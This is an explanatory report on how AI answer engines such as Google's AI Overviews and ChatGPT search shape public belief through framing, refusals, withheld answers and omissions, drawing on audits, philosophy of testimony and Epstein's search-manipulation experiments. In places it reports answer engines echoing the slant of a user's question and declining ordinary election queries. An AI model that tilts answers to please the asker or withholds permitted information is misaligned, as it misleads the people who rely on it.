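# How AI Answer Engines' Framing and Refusals Shape Public Belief

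## What changes when a search engine answers the question itself

An answer engine is a system that replies to a question with a written answer instead of a list of web pages. The answer is written by a language model, which is software trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. The model usually works from web pages the system has just retrieved, and it often cites them. The most widely seen examples are AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places at the top of some results pages, and chatbots that can search the web, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Before these systems, a web search returned a ranked list of links, and the user chose which to open. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) describe the change as a move from navigation to synthesis, in which users read a single answer instead of picking a source.

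The change matters for public belief because it shifts who writes the text from which readers form their views. With a ranked list of links, outside publishers wrote nearly all of it. With an answer engine, the company that runs the system also determines whether an answer appears, which pages it draws on, how it is worded and what it leaves out. Some of this is deliberate policy and some is a side effect of how engineers trained the model, but readers can't tell which from the answer alone.

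### One question, two systems

Suppose a city is about to vote on adding fluoride to its drinking water, and a resident searches "should a city add fluoride to its water". Fluoride protects teeth from decay, and many American cities have added it since the 1940s. Opponents object to treating people without their individual consent and cite research on children's brain development. In 2024, the US National Toxicology Program concluded with moderate confidence that fluoride above 1.5 milligrams per litre is associated with lower IQ in children. At the time, US health authorities recommended 0.7 milligrams per litre for city water.

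A traditional search engine searches its index, a stored copy of much of the web, for pages that match the query. It scores them on relevance, signs of quality, freshness and sometimes the user's location, then lists about ten titles with a short extract under each. The resident might see a health agency, a local newspaper, a campaign against fluoridation and an encyclopedia article, and would have to decide what to conclude from them.

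An answer engine adds several steps. Google first decides whether to show an AI answer at all. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), Google's stated policy is to show an AI Overview where it expects one to add something to the ordinary results and has high confidence in its quality, and to withhold it on "sensitive, explicit, rapidly evolving, or dangerous topics". Google does not publish the thresholds. A chatbot nearly always replies, so its software instead has to select between searching the web and answering from what the model learned in training.

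The system next retrieves pages, and may use an ordinary search engine to do so. It then assembles a prompt, the model's input text. In the sequence that *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes, the prompt contains the user's question, the retrieved pages and an instruction to write a self-contained answer from them. The model writes the answer, and the system adds citations that link statements to pages. For AI Overviews, Google uses a custom version of Gemini, its family of language models, with its ranking system and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things.

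Safety and policy filters can act at any stage. A company may screen the question before the model receives it, train the model to decline certain requests, write standing instructions about tone and balance into the prompt, or check the finished text and block it if it breaks policy. Outsiders can rarely tell which of these produced a given result.

### Where the provider's choices reach the reader

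Four of these choices affect what the resident reads: whether to answer, which sources to use, how to frame the answer and what to leave out. Each had a counterpart in the ranked list, which was never neutral. A search engine that puts the campaign group first and the health agency eleventh has made an editorial choice, even if no employee looked at the query.

Search engines hardly ever had to decide whether to answer a query before, because almost any query returned links. Companies exercised discretion through ranking, and removed results outright mostly for spam or legal demands. Now one question can produce an AI answer while a similar one produces only links. Estimates of how often AI answers appear range from about one search in seven to two in three, though they come from very different sets of queries. Xu and colleagues found that politically sensitive topics triggered AI Overviews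 markedly less often than other topics, which they read as a sign of undisclosed editorial discretion.

Choosing *what to draw on* resembles ranking, since both pick a few pages out of millions, but a results list shows each publisher's name beside its own words, while an answer blends several pages into one text. The answer's sources can also differ from the top-ranked pages. Google describes the citations in AI Overviews as coming from top web results, yet 29.8% of the domains that Xu and colleagues found in them were absent from the first page of results for the same search. The model's training is another source, which no citation reveals. Venkit and colleagues note that developers have had limited success in making models write only from the documents they are given. Part of the fluoride answer may therefore come from text that the resident has no way to look up.

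On a results page, publishers did most of the framing. The search engine influenced it through the order of the links and the extract it chose from each page, but a search about fluoridation could still show a headline about children's teeth directly above one about children's brains. A written answer has to put one frame first, and it usually keeps a single tone throughout. The user's wording can also help set that frame. "Why should we fluoridate water" and "why should we not" may each produce arguments for the side the wording implies.

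A ranked list in effect *leaves out* material by putting it on the second page, where few people look, but users know that page exists, and each link leads to a publisher's full case. A 150-word answer omits most of what the retrieved pages contain, and a fluent paragraph gives no sign of what is missing. An AI Overview appears above the ordinary links, so users can still scroll down to them, though they click them less when a summary appears.

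### Framing, refusal, withheld answer and omission

Framing is the choice of which considerations an answer stresses, in what order and in what words. Each statement in the answer may still be true. Researchers divide framing into two kinds. The first, *equivalence framing*, presents the same information in logically equivalent words. In a classic experiment published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Of the people told that the first programme would save 200 for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same expected outcome, compared with 22% of those told that 400 would die under it.

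*Emphasis framing* stresses some relevant considerations over others. One answer about fluoride might open with tooth decay among poor children, and another with consent to medical treatment. Both may be entirely accurate, but they invite different conclusions. Most framing in AI answers is of this kind, and its effects are harder to interpret than those of equivalence framing. In an equivalence experiment, the information stays constant, so any shift in opinion comes from wording alone. Someone who changes their mind after reading an emphasis frame may have learned or remembered a relevant fact and responded sensibly to it, so a measured shift does not by itself show that anyone was misled.

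Three other terms cover ways in which a reader can go without information.

- A **refusal** is a reply that openly declines to answer. In 2024 Google restricted its Gemini chatbot on elections, and users who asked about candidates got a message that it was still learning how to answer and a suggestion to try Google Search. The user at least knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere.
- A **withheld answer** is a search that returns no AI answer although similar searches do, with no notice to the user. In 2024 about 1% of the Covid queries that Aral and colleagues sent to Google returned an AI Overview, against 51% of health queries in the seven countries that then had the feature. By 2025 the Covid figure was 66%. They attribute the jump to the change of US administration, but that is conjecture: two snapshots a year apart cannot show why Google's system changed. In seven of their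 searches Xu and colleagues found a notice in the page's code that no AI Overview was available, in an element that the user could not see.
- An **omission** is relevant information left out of an answer that is otherwise given. If the fluoride answer reported the finding about IQ without the concentration at which it applies, every word could be true and the resident would still lack the fact that matters most for the vote.

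Framing and omission overlap, since an answer that stresses one side heavily has less room for the other. Venkit and colleagues observed both in a study of 21 people with technical expertise, who used Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat alongside Google Search. Participants ran debate questions worded for or against a position, such as why zoos should or should not exist. Nineteen of the 21 objected to one-sided answers. One noticed that an answer took the side implied by the question, although the pages it cited discussed both negatives and positives, so retrieval was not to blame in this case. The group was small and the systems are now old, so the study shows that this type of failure can occur but is weak evidence of how often it occurs today.

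### From answer boxes to AI Mode

Google answered some questions on the results page long before it used language models to do so. From 2014 it showed featured snippets, boxes above the ranked list that each held a passage copied from one web page. Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant went further by reading out a single reply, and a smart speaker has no screen to show alternatives. In both cases the company chose the passage, but much of the wording still came from an identifiable publisher.

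ChatGPT, released in November 2022, wrote answers in its own words, at first drawing only on its training. Microsoft added a chatbot with web search to Bing a few months later, and the start-up Perplexity built its product around cited answers. Google tested generated summaries in 2023 and launched them in the United States as AI Overviews in May 2024. Aral and colleagues sent the same queries from 243 countries and territories in 2024 and 2025, and found AI Overviews in 7 of them the first year and 229 the second. OpenAI brought web search to ChatGPT in late 2024, and Google introduced AI Mode, a conversational version of Search, in 2025.

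Google has since been combining these products. In May 2026 it redesigned its search box, and GBH's *Ask AI or just Google it* (2026) described the redesign as part of a merger of artificial intelligence and traditional web search. According to Google's *A new era for AI Search*, a user can ask a follow-up question inside an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode, which keeps the context of the first question. By July the company had brought the two into "one seamless Search experience", Google's chief executive Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. A resident who starts with a keyword search about fluoride can now end up in a long exchange with a chatbot without intending to.

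The companies report very large audiences. AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026 and AI Mode had over 1 billion, according to Pichai (2026) in *I/O 2026*. The separate Gemini app reached 1 billion users by late October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* puts ChatGPT at more than 1 billion weekly users. OpenAI's Adam Fry has since put the number at 1.2 billion, and Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes Fry as saying that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" are now roughly one-fifth of Google's volume. That would be about 3 billion a day if Google handles 16 billion searches a day, the figure Aral and colleagues use.

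These numbers are hard to interpret. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out that OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison. "Search-like" could cover many kinds of requests or only a few. Weekly and monthly counts are also not directly comparable. And people choose to open ChatGPT, while AI Overviews appear in ordinary searches, so Google's 2.5 billion includes people who never asked for an AI answer and may not have read it.

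### How researchers measure the effect

Reaching a large audience does not prove influence, and the studies that look for influence differ in what they can show. In a *randomized experiment*, researchers assign people to conditions by chance. They might show 500 people an answer about fluoride that stresses dental health and another 500 one that stresses consent, then ask both groups how they would vote. Chance assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their replies larger than chance would produce comes from the answers. The weakness is that the setting is unrealistic, because participants read what the researchers give them, often on a subject they did not choose, and usually report their views minutes later.

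In a *field experiment*, researchers still assign people at random but observe them in ordinary life, for instance by using a browser extension to hide AI Overviews from half of the volunteers for some weeks. This works well for recording behaviour, but beliefs are harder to measure because people search for many different things, and few searches concern a question on which anyone has measured their opinion.

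In an *audit*, researchers send a fixed set of queries to a deployed system and score the results, without involving any readers. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, so a change in the answer rate, the share of queries that show an AI answer, could not come from people asking different things. Audits can expose one-sided sourcing or silence on a topic, but they cannot show whether either changed what anyone believed. Their findings also depend on the choice of queries and on where and when the test is run. For example, Xu and colleagues sent 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in spring 2026, all from one location in Virginia.

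Surveys ask people what they use, trust and remember. They can cover a whole population, but people recall their own searches poorly. If heavy chatbot users are more likely to hold some opinion, that may be only because people with that opinion like chatbots.

Experimenters often report their results as an effect size called Cohen's *d*. It is the difference between the average scores of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average:

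$$d = \frac{\text{average of group A} - \text{average of group B}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Suppose people rate their support for fluoridation from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20. If the group that read about dental health averages 55 and the other group 50, then *d* = 5/20 = 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the two groups would overlap by about 90%, and a random person from the first group would be more supportive than a random person from the second 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

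A shift of that size can still matter when opinion is close. In the example, about 60% of the first group is above the midpoint of the scale, compared with half of the second. That difference would decide an evenly split vote if the effect reached every voter and lasted until polling day. An average shift of 5 points could also mean that everyone moved by 5 points, or that a quarter of the readers moved by 20 and the rest didn't move. An experiment needs about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.25, so a smaller experiment that finds no effect is only weak evidence that the answers had none.

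## Arguments that a single answer carries more influence than a list

Long before search engines wrote answers, scholars argued that ranking links gave the engines political power. Critics of AI search have extended that argument to the text of the answer. Their case combines several claims about how people trust answers, compare sources and stop searching, and some of these claims could be true even if others are false.

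### From ranking pages to answering questions

In *Shaping the web* (2007, first published in 2000), Introna and Nissenbaum argued that search engines systematically favour some sites and exclude others, partly by design and partly by accident. They did not expect competition to fix this. Granka (2010) recounts in *The Politics of Search* that they thought a market for search would cater to mass tastes, and that they wanted public oversight and disclosure of the ranking algorithms. They also assumed that people would click the first useful result and look no further.

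Granka, who worked at Google as well as Stanford, answered that full disclosure would help spammers far more than readers. She also thought critics should examine what a single query returns, such as whether the eleventh result adds anything to the first ten, instead of counting traffic across the whole web. *Does Google shape what we know?* raises a related objection, that it is hard to see what search engines bias people towards except those people's own preferences. This objection is weaker for answer engines, because users' clicks feed back into a search ranking, but someone reading a written answer has no alternative wording beside it to click on.

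A direct answer meets a possibly complex need with one reply and no further interaction. The user gains speed and convenience but risks errors and a "reduced hypothesis space for decision making", meaning that they consider fewer possibilities. Martin Potthast described this trade-off in a talk summarised in *Conversational Search* (2020), and developed it with Matthias Hagen and Benno Stein in *The Dilemma of the Direct Answer*. Potthast thought voice assistants were the extreme case, because they usually give no hint that other answers exist.

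Four Google researchers went much further in *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021). They argued that search engines return ranked lists because they cannot answer questions, which leaves the work to the user. They proposed replacing the search index with one language model that would write an answer and cite evidence for it, as a good Wikipedia entry does. For a query about the health benefits and risks of red wine, a search engine returns relevant pages, and an ordinary language model returns fluent text without showing where it came from. Their system would set out the evidence for both benefits and risks, with references. They wanted answers to draw on authoritative sources, show where the information came from, avoid bias, cover diverse perspectives and use plain language, but they admitted that even measuring these qualities would be hard. They labelled the paper a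 research proposal, not a plan for any Google product.

Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, objected to the goal of answering searches directly as well as to the technology. People search to learn about a subject and compare options, and often don't know what to ask until they have seen what exists. For example, a tenant who searches "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" will match pages from governments, charities, religious groups and predatory companies. A list shows the tenant this range of sources, which a blended answer may hide. Shah and Bender accepted that a direct answer can suit a simple lookup, but warned about sensitive ones, such as how many drinks someone on the opioid OxyContin can have.

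Part of their case rested on the limits of language models in 2022. For instance, they doubted that a model would recognise that the right number for a 24-hour advice nurse depends on the caller's insurance. Current chatbots can ask which insurer the caller has, and can list several kinds of help for a tenant. The objection about choice still applies, because the company's system chooses which kinds of help to list.

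### Trust in a source that nobody can inspect

Philosophers disagree about why it is reasonable to believe *testimony*, their word for what people learn from someone else's say-so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes two views. Reductionists think testimony needs support from other sources, such as past experience of a speaker's reliability, while anti-reductionists think it gives some warrant for belief by itself.

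Answer engines pose a problem for both reductionist and anti-reductionist views of testimony. A resident who reads a health agency's page about fluoride may know who runs the agency and how it has performed. If she reads an AI answer, she knows the company's name but not why the answer emphasizes what it does. An anti-reductionist would let her believe the answer unless something looks wrong, but a fluent answer can be badly incomplete without looking wrong. Most accounts of testimony also assume a human speaker, so philosophers dispute whether generated text counts as testimony.

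Miller and Record argued in *Justified Belief in a Digital Age* (2013) that when an ordinary search engine conceals how it filters information, its users cannot tell whether the results are biased or incomplete, which puts the justification of their beliefs in doubt. They proposed that people supplement filtered results using the skills they already apply to newspapers and other traditional media.

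*Appraising Black-Boxed Technology* defends a more relaxed position and describes four kinds of reasons users can have for trusting a device without looking inside it. This seems right for many facts. Most people couldn't explain how their thermometer works, but they can compare it with another one. Someone who has checked a hundred answers from an engine and found 95 of them correct has good reason to believe the next one on a similar subject.

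A track record helps much less with framing. The resident can check the fluoride level that US authorities recommended, but an answer that opens with tooth decay and mentions consent only in the last line would pass every such check. Only a reader who already knew the debate would notice the emphasis. A record can also go out of date without notice when the company changes its system.

The argument about influence needs evidence that people do trust these answers, whether or not they should. Shah and Bender cite research suggesting that a conversational style makes people more trusting. Citations may also increase trust. Aral and colleagues describe a large experiment in which reference links raised trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong.

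*A Moderate Proposal for Radically Better AI-powered Web Search* (Stanford HAI, 2021), by Omar Khattab, Christopher Potts and Matei Zaharia, includes an example of how an answer can be wrong even when it comes with a source. A language model gives 1891 as the year Stanford University was founded and, when the user asks for a source, names the university's "About" page. The correct year is 1885; the first students enrolled in 1891. The user can discover the mistake only by opening the page, which the answer was supposed to make unnecessary.

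### Anchoring and primacy

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to a starting value when making an estimate. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. *Primacy* is the extra weight people give to whatever comes first. Solomon Asch showed in 1946 that a person described as "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious" made a better impression than one described by the same words in reverse order.

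An AI Overview usually comes first on the page, so readers tend to have a conclusion in mind before they reach the links. A reader who has just been told that fluoridation is safe at recommended levels might dismiss a headline about children's IQ as scaremongering. If she had seen the headline first, she might have found the same reassurance evasive.

Anchoring can't by itself explain why an answer would have more influence than the top link, because a ranked list also has a first item. The argument needs a further claim, perhaps that a summary states a conclusion that a link's title only hints at, or that readers take the summary for the search engine's own verdict. The classic anchoring results also concern numbers that people know little about. Applying them to opinions on a familiar political issue is a large extrapolation, because most people already have a view that acts as their anchor.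 Later experiments have varied where AI summaries appear on the page, which is a more direct test than the anchoring studies of the 1970s.

### Disagreement that readers no longer see

Disagreement among sources is evidence that a question may be unsettled. On a results page about fluoride, a reader can see the disagreement from the titles alone. When an AI system writes a single answer instead, the reader learns of the disagreement only if the system includes it.

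Shah and Bender think answering at all suggests "a finality to the answer". In 2021, Google responded to the question "What is the ugliest language in India?" with a text snippet naming Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. Google should have challenged the question, because answering it endorsed the assumption that some language is the ugliest.

Metzler and colleagues had asked that answers on controversial topics cover both sides fairly. Shah and Bender replied that readers gain little from learning that two views exist without learning how widely people hold each one or what kind of source supports it. Giving a fringe idea as much space as a well-supported one is called *false balance*, and critics have long faulted journalists for it, notably on climate change.

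Lists are open to the same complaint, though. Shah and Bender call it clearly insufficient for search engines to show misinformation side by side with credible sources. Unlike ten links, a good written answer can explain that the finding on IQ concerns fluoride above the recommended level, and that the dispute over consent is about values and would remain whatever the science showed. Deployed systems may not write such answers, and Aral and colleagues did measure less variety in AI answers than in ordinary search results. The loss of visible disagreement is best thought of as a default that companies could change.

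### The lower cost of stopping early

Search is free to use but takes effort. *Delphic Costs and Benefits in Web Search* (2023) counts the costs of access, thought, interaction and time, along with some loss of privacy. A reader who weighed these perfectly would open another page only if

$$p \times v > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the page would change her decision, *v* is what a better decision is worth to her, and *c* is the cost of reading it.

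An AI answer barely changes *c*, since the links are still there. It lowers *p*, because a reader with a complete-looking answer expects less from another page. It also makes stopping right away more practical, since a summary gives her a conclusion, while a glance at ten links gives her only titles and extracts. Stopping early has only benefits if the question is the height of Mount Fuji. If the question is about fluoridation, her estimate of *p* may be far too low, because she can't see from the answer what is missing.

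*Beyond Accurate Answers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) discusses "good abandonment", in which people leave a results page without clicking because a direct answer already met their need. Click data can't distinguish these satisfied readers from those who would have changed their minds after reading the next page.

The argument also assumes that further checking helps, and there is some evidence against this. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), 22 people each completed four tasks involving web search and a chatbot. Using at least one checking tactic had almost no correlation (0.03) with getting the right answer. With only 88 sessions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.2. People may also check most when a task is hard, which would hide a real benefit. The study is a reason not to assume that one more click would have prevented a reader's mistake,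 but it doesn't show that checking is useless.

### When everyone gets the same wrong answer

Shared error affects a whole population, whereas the mechanisms discussed so far affect readers one at a time. Shared error would matter even if every reader trusted the engine exactly as much as its accuracy warranted.

Suppose five news outlets have equal audiences, and each is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. Everyone believes their own outlet, and the outlets' mistakes are independent. The average reader is then wrong on 10% of questions. A majority of readers is wrong only when at least three outlets err together:

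$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086$$

That is about 0.86% of questions. All five outlets are wrong together on just one question in 100,000.

If five readers each believe a different source that is right 90% of the time, and the sources err independently, most of the readers will be wrong on about 0.9% of questions. If all five instead believe one answer engine that is right 95% of the time, each reader is wrong half as often, but they are all wrong on the same 5% of questions. A mistaken majority is therefore almost six times as common.

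Which arrangement is better depends on what people do with the answers. If they are checking whether two medicines are safe to take together, the single engine is clearly better, because half as many people come to harm. In a referendum, scattered mistakes rarely add up to a majority, while a shared one can decide the result. Shared mistakes are also harder to correct. Someone whose outlet got a fact wrong will probably meet a neighbour whose outlet got it right, but if everyone relies on the single engine, the neighbours have all been given the same wrong answer.

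Most of the contrast comes from the assumption of independence, which is unrealistic. News outlets reprint the same agency reports and quote the same officials. Suppose that on a share *s* of questions all five outlets repeat one common source, itself right 90% of the time, and that they work independently on the rest. Each outlet is still right 90% of the time, but now

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = 0.1s + 0.0086(1-s)$$

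| Source of answers | Average reader wrong | Majority wrong | Everyone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five outlets, fully independent | 10% | 0.86% | 0.001% |
| Five outlets, common source on 25% of questions | 10% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Five outlets, common source on 50% of questions | 10% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| Five outlets, common source on every question | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One engine | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Once the outlets share a source on about 45% of questions, they produce a mistaken majority as often as the engine does, and their average reader is still wrong twice as often as the engine's. People also did not rely on five separate outlets before AI answers. If most people used the same search engine and opened the same top link, they were already making the same mistakes.

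The engines' independence also matters. If three engines had equal audiences and were each right 95% of the time, independently of one another, most users would get a wrong answer on only 0.7% of questions. Real engines are unlikely to be that independent, since their models learn from much of the same text and may retrieve the same pages. Shared error therefore depends more on how many separate sources a society relies on, and so on market power, than on whether the reply comes as prose or as links.

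Framing doesn't fit the calculation neatly, because a frame is not right or wrong in the way a fact is. If a company's system habitually puts safety before consent, that emphasis reaches every user on every relevant question, not just 5% of them. But if the framing follows the user's wording, people who slant their questions differently get different answers, which may push them further apart.

### Replies to the argument

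Defenders of AI answers can point out that few people studied a list of search results carefully. Granka reports eye-tracking research in which users scanned three or four results on average, fewer for trivia and more when money was at stake. Scanning a result also falls far short of reading the page it links to. If a typical user opens one page, it is fairer to compare an AI answer with one article than with a whole list.

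In the shared-error example, a reader who relies on a single page is wrong on 10% of questions. If she reads three equally accurate pages with independent mistakes and goes with the majority, she is wrong on 2.8%. The engine is wrong on 5%, so using it makes hurried readers who would have opened one page more accurate, but makes careful readers less accurate if they stop comparing pages.

Granka also describes experiments in which researchers reversed the order of the results, putting the tenth first. Users took longer, opened more results, chose lower-ranked ones and were more likely to rephrase the query. People can evidently notice when the top results are poor, which gives some hope that they would also spot a bad AI answer. But the participants had other results to compare with the bad ones, and someone who reads only an AI summary does not.

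A synthesis can also show more sides than any one article. A campaign group's page against fluoridation will rarely make the best case for fluoridation, but an answer that draws on five pages may present both sides. This gives a wider range of views to the many people who would otherwise have read one partisan page. Khattab, Potts and Zaharia argued that a system could write an original answer and still link each statement to its source.

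Influence is not a fault in itself, either, because a more accurate source should move people further. An undecided reader should be 90% confident in an answer from a source that is right 90% of the time, and 95% confident if the source is right 95% of the time. This is probably the most important reply, because it requires critics to show that people move further than the source's accuracy on that kind of question justifies. An engine's record on dates and dosages is weak evidence of how it handles a contested vote.

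### Predictions that separate the two sides

Both sides expect AI answers to change some minds, so an experiment that compares an answer with no information at all can't decide between them. These comparisons could:

- **The same material in two formats.** Researchers could give one group a written answer and another group links to the pages behind it. If the single answer has extra influence, the first group should move further. If the gap disappears once both groups have read the same amount, the format matters only because it changes how much people read.
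- **Correct and incorrect answers.** If trust follows accuracy, people should move less when an answer is wrong or one-sided and they have some means of noticing. Equal movement in both cases would support the critics.
- **Summary above or below the links.** Anchoring and primacy imply a larger effect at the top. Readers who respond only to content should reach the same view from either position, provided that they read the same things.
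- **A sentence reporting that sources disagree.** Adding one should make readers less confident if hidden disagreement was the problem. It should do little if they already assumed that experts differ.
- **Removing the summary.** Hiding it should lead people to open more pages. The critics' case requires that they also reach different or better-founded conclusions, because extra clicks that leave beliefs unchanged would mean that stopping early cost them little.
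- **Mistakes across a population.** If answer engines synchronise error, people who use the same one should hold the same false beliefs more often than people who share a conventional search engine. This is the hardest prediction to test, since researchers would have to track the beliefs of large groups on many questions, and people who choose the same engine may resemble each other already.

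## Experiments with biased rankings and answer boxes

Years before language models wrote search answers, researchers were testing whether the arrangement of a results page could change people's minds. Robert Epstein, a psychologist at the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology, a California nonprofit, led the best-known experiments. In 2015, he and Ronald Robertson published the first large set in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*. SEME is the shift in undecided people's preferences when pages that favour one side rank higher.

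### How the experiments work

Epstein's team has used much the same procedure ever since. Epstein (2023), in *America's Digital Shield*, described it to a US Senate subcommittee:

1. Participants read a short, neutral biography of each candidate, rate the candidates and say whom they would vote for today.
2. The researchers assign each person by chance to a ranking that favours candidate A, a ranking that favours candidate B or, usually, a control ranking that favours neither.
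3. Participants spend up to 15 minutes on Kadoodle, a mock search engine that looks like Google. It offers 30 real search results over five pages, and each result opens a copy of a real web page.
4. They answer the first set of questions again.
5. The researchers ask whether anything about the results bothered them, and search the comments for signs that they noticed the bias.

Every participant can reach the same 30 pages, and only the order differs. Independent raters score the pages beforehand, so a ranking that favors candidate A runs from the page most favorable to her to the page most favorable to her opponent. The question about being "bothered" is deliberately vague because people asked directly about bias tend to say they saw it. Epstein and Robertson accept that this wording probably misses some people who did notice the bias.

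### A 40% shift that moves 20 people in 100

The team's main measure is *vote manipulation power* (VMP). If *x* people in the biased groups favour the promoted candidate before searching, and *x′* favour that candidate afterwards, then

$$\text{VMP} = \frac{x' - x}{x}$$

Suppose 100 undecided people take part, and the promoted candidate has 50 supporters at the start and 70 at the end. VMP is the 20 added supporters divided by the original 50, or 40%. Most pollsters would say support rose from 50% to 70%, a gain of 20 percentage points. Someone who reads about "a 40% shift" will probably picture 40 voters in 100 changing sides, which is twice the real number.

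The measure also depends heavily on the starting point. A candidate who goes from 10 supporters to 30 gains the same 20 points, but her VMP is 200%. When support starts near half, as it does in most of these experiments, halving the VMP gives roughly the change in percentage points.

### The United States and India

The first three experiments took place in San Diego, with 102 people in each. Epstein and Robertson used the 2010 Australian election, between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, because Americans were unlikely to have opinions about it. Participants rated their familiarity with the candidates at 1.4 out of 10 on average. Vote manipulation power (VMP) was 48.4%, 63.3% and 36.7% in the three experiments, respectively. In the third, the researchers disguised the bias by moving one result for the other candidate into third place. No participants showed signs of noticing the bias in that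 experiment, compared with a quarter who did in the first.

They then repeated the disguised version online with 2,100 people from all 50 states. Among the 1,400 who saw biased rankings, the number backing the promoted candidate rose from 701 to 961, a VMP of 37.1% and a gain of 18.6 percentage points. Gillard also gained 6.3 points in the control group, where the ranking favoured neither candidate, so the pages seem to have helped her slightly. After allowing for that drift, the biased order raised support for Gillard by about 18 points and for Abbott by about 19. This is a large effect for a few minutes of reading, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance in a sample this size.

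The fifth experiment was closer to real conditions. During India's 2014 national election, Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,150 undecided voters there and showed each of them a ranking that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. These voters knew the candidates well, rating their familiarity at about 8 out of 10. The number supporting the promoted candidates rose from 728 to 805, a VMP of 10.6%. This was an increase of 3.6 percentage points, about a fifth of the American shift.

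Epstein and Robertson also give a higher figure for India, 19.8%, which excludes 56 people who responded against the bias. Their counts imply that 133 people switched towards the promoted candidate and 56 switched away. Excluding everyone who switched away would produce an apparent effect even if people had switched at random, so 10.6% is the better figure. Epstein and Robertson defend the exclusion by arguing that a search company could avoid sending biased rankings to people who would react against them. But the company would have to identify those people in advance, and the experiment identified them only afterwards.

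### What bias alerts did

In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the procedure with 3,600 people in 39 countries, using David Cameron and Ed Miliband from the 2015 British election as the candidates. With no warning on the page, VMP was 39.0%, very close to the earlier American result.

Other participants saw an alert banner naming the candidate whom the ranking favoured, which cut the shift to 22.1%. When the researchers also marked each result with the candidate it favoured, the shift fell to 13.8%, about a third of its size without alerts. People who saw alerts spent more time on lower-ranked results, which suggests that the alerts worked partly by changing what people read.

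The team concluded that only alternating the results removes the effect completely. This is almost true by definition, because an alternating list has no favoured candidate. Alternation would also be hard to apply beyond elections, since people use search engines because they rank some pages above others. The alerts have a practical problem too, because somebody has to rate the pages, and the raters' judgement becomes another editorial choice.

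Noticing the bias without an alert did not protect people. In the 2015 online experiment, VMP was 45.0% among the 120 people who noticed and 36.3% among the rest. Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust search rankings so much that they take a visible preference as a recommendation. However, chance could easily produce a gap this size in a group of 120, and the people who noticed the bias may have read more of the biased pages.

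### Fracking, AI and sexual orientation

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, applied the design to topics other than elections. Their 1,137 American participants each searched for information on one of three questions: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking (a method of extracting oil and gas from rock) is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. The study excluded people with strong beliefs about the topic. Epstein and Li collected the data in March 2016.

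The number of people choosing the promoted view grew by 25.0% on the topic of AI, 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on sexual orientation. The table lists these results alongside the 2015 experiments and converts them into percentage points.

| Experiment | People shown biased rankings | Favoured the promoted side, before and after | VMP | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, bias undisguised | 68 | 31 → 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
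| San Diego, light disguise | 68 | 30 → 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 |
| San Diego, stronger disguise | 68 | 30 → 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 |
| United States, online | 1,400 | 701 → 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
| India, during an election | 2,150 | 728 → 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 |
| Artificial intelligence | 246 | 124 → 155 | 25.0% | 12.6 |
| Fracking | 286 | 136 → 178 | 30.9% | 14.7 |
| Sexual orientation | 252 | 135 → 159 | 17.8% | 9.5 |

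The shifts were smaller when people already knew the subject. Epstein and Li's participants were much more familiar with the arguments about sexual orientation than with those about AI or fracking, and their opinions shifted least on that topic. In the 2015 online experiment, VMP was 19.3% among people who knew the Australian candidates fairly well and 38.7% among those who didn't. These results are consistent with each other, but three topics and one live election can't establish a rule.

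Epstein and Li also asked for opinions on an 11-point scale. Average views moved about one point towards the promoted side on each topic, or roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, a small to medium effect.

### Answer boxes and voice assistants

Google's featured snippets raised the possibility that a single answer could influence people as much as a whole ranking. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this in three experiments with 1,736 Americans, reported in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*. They use the term "Answer Bot Effect" for any change in opinion that comes from a device giving one answer to a question.

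In the first experiment, participants saw biased rankings about the Australian election, and half of them also saw an answer box with the same bias. VMP was 44.1% among the 208 people without a box and 48.7% among the 213 with one, a difference that chance could easily explain. The box reduced clicks from 4.25 results per person to 3.35.

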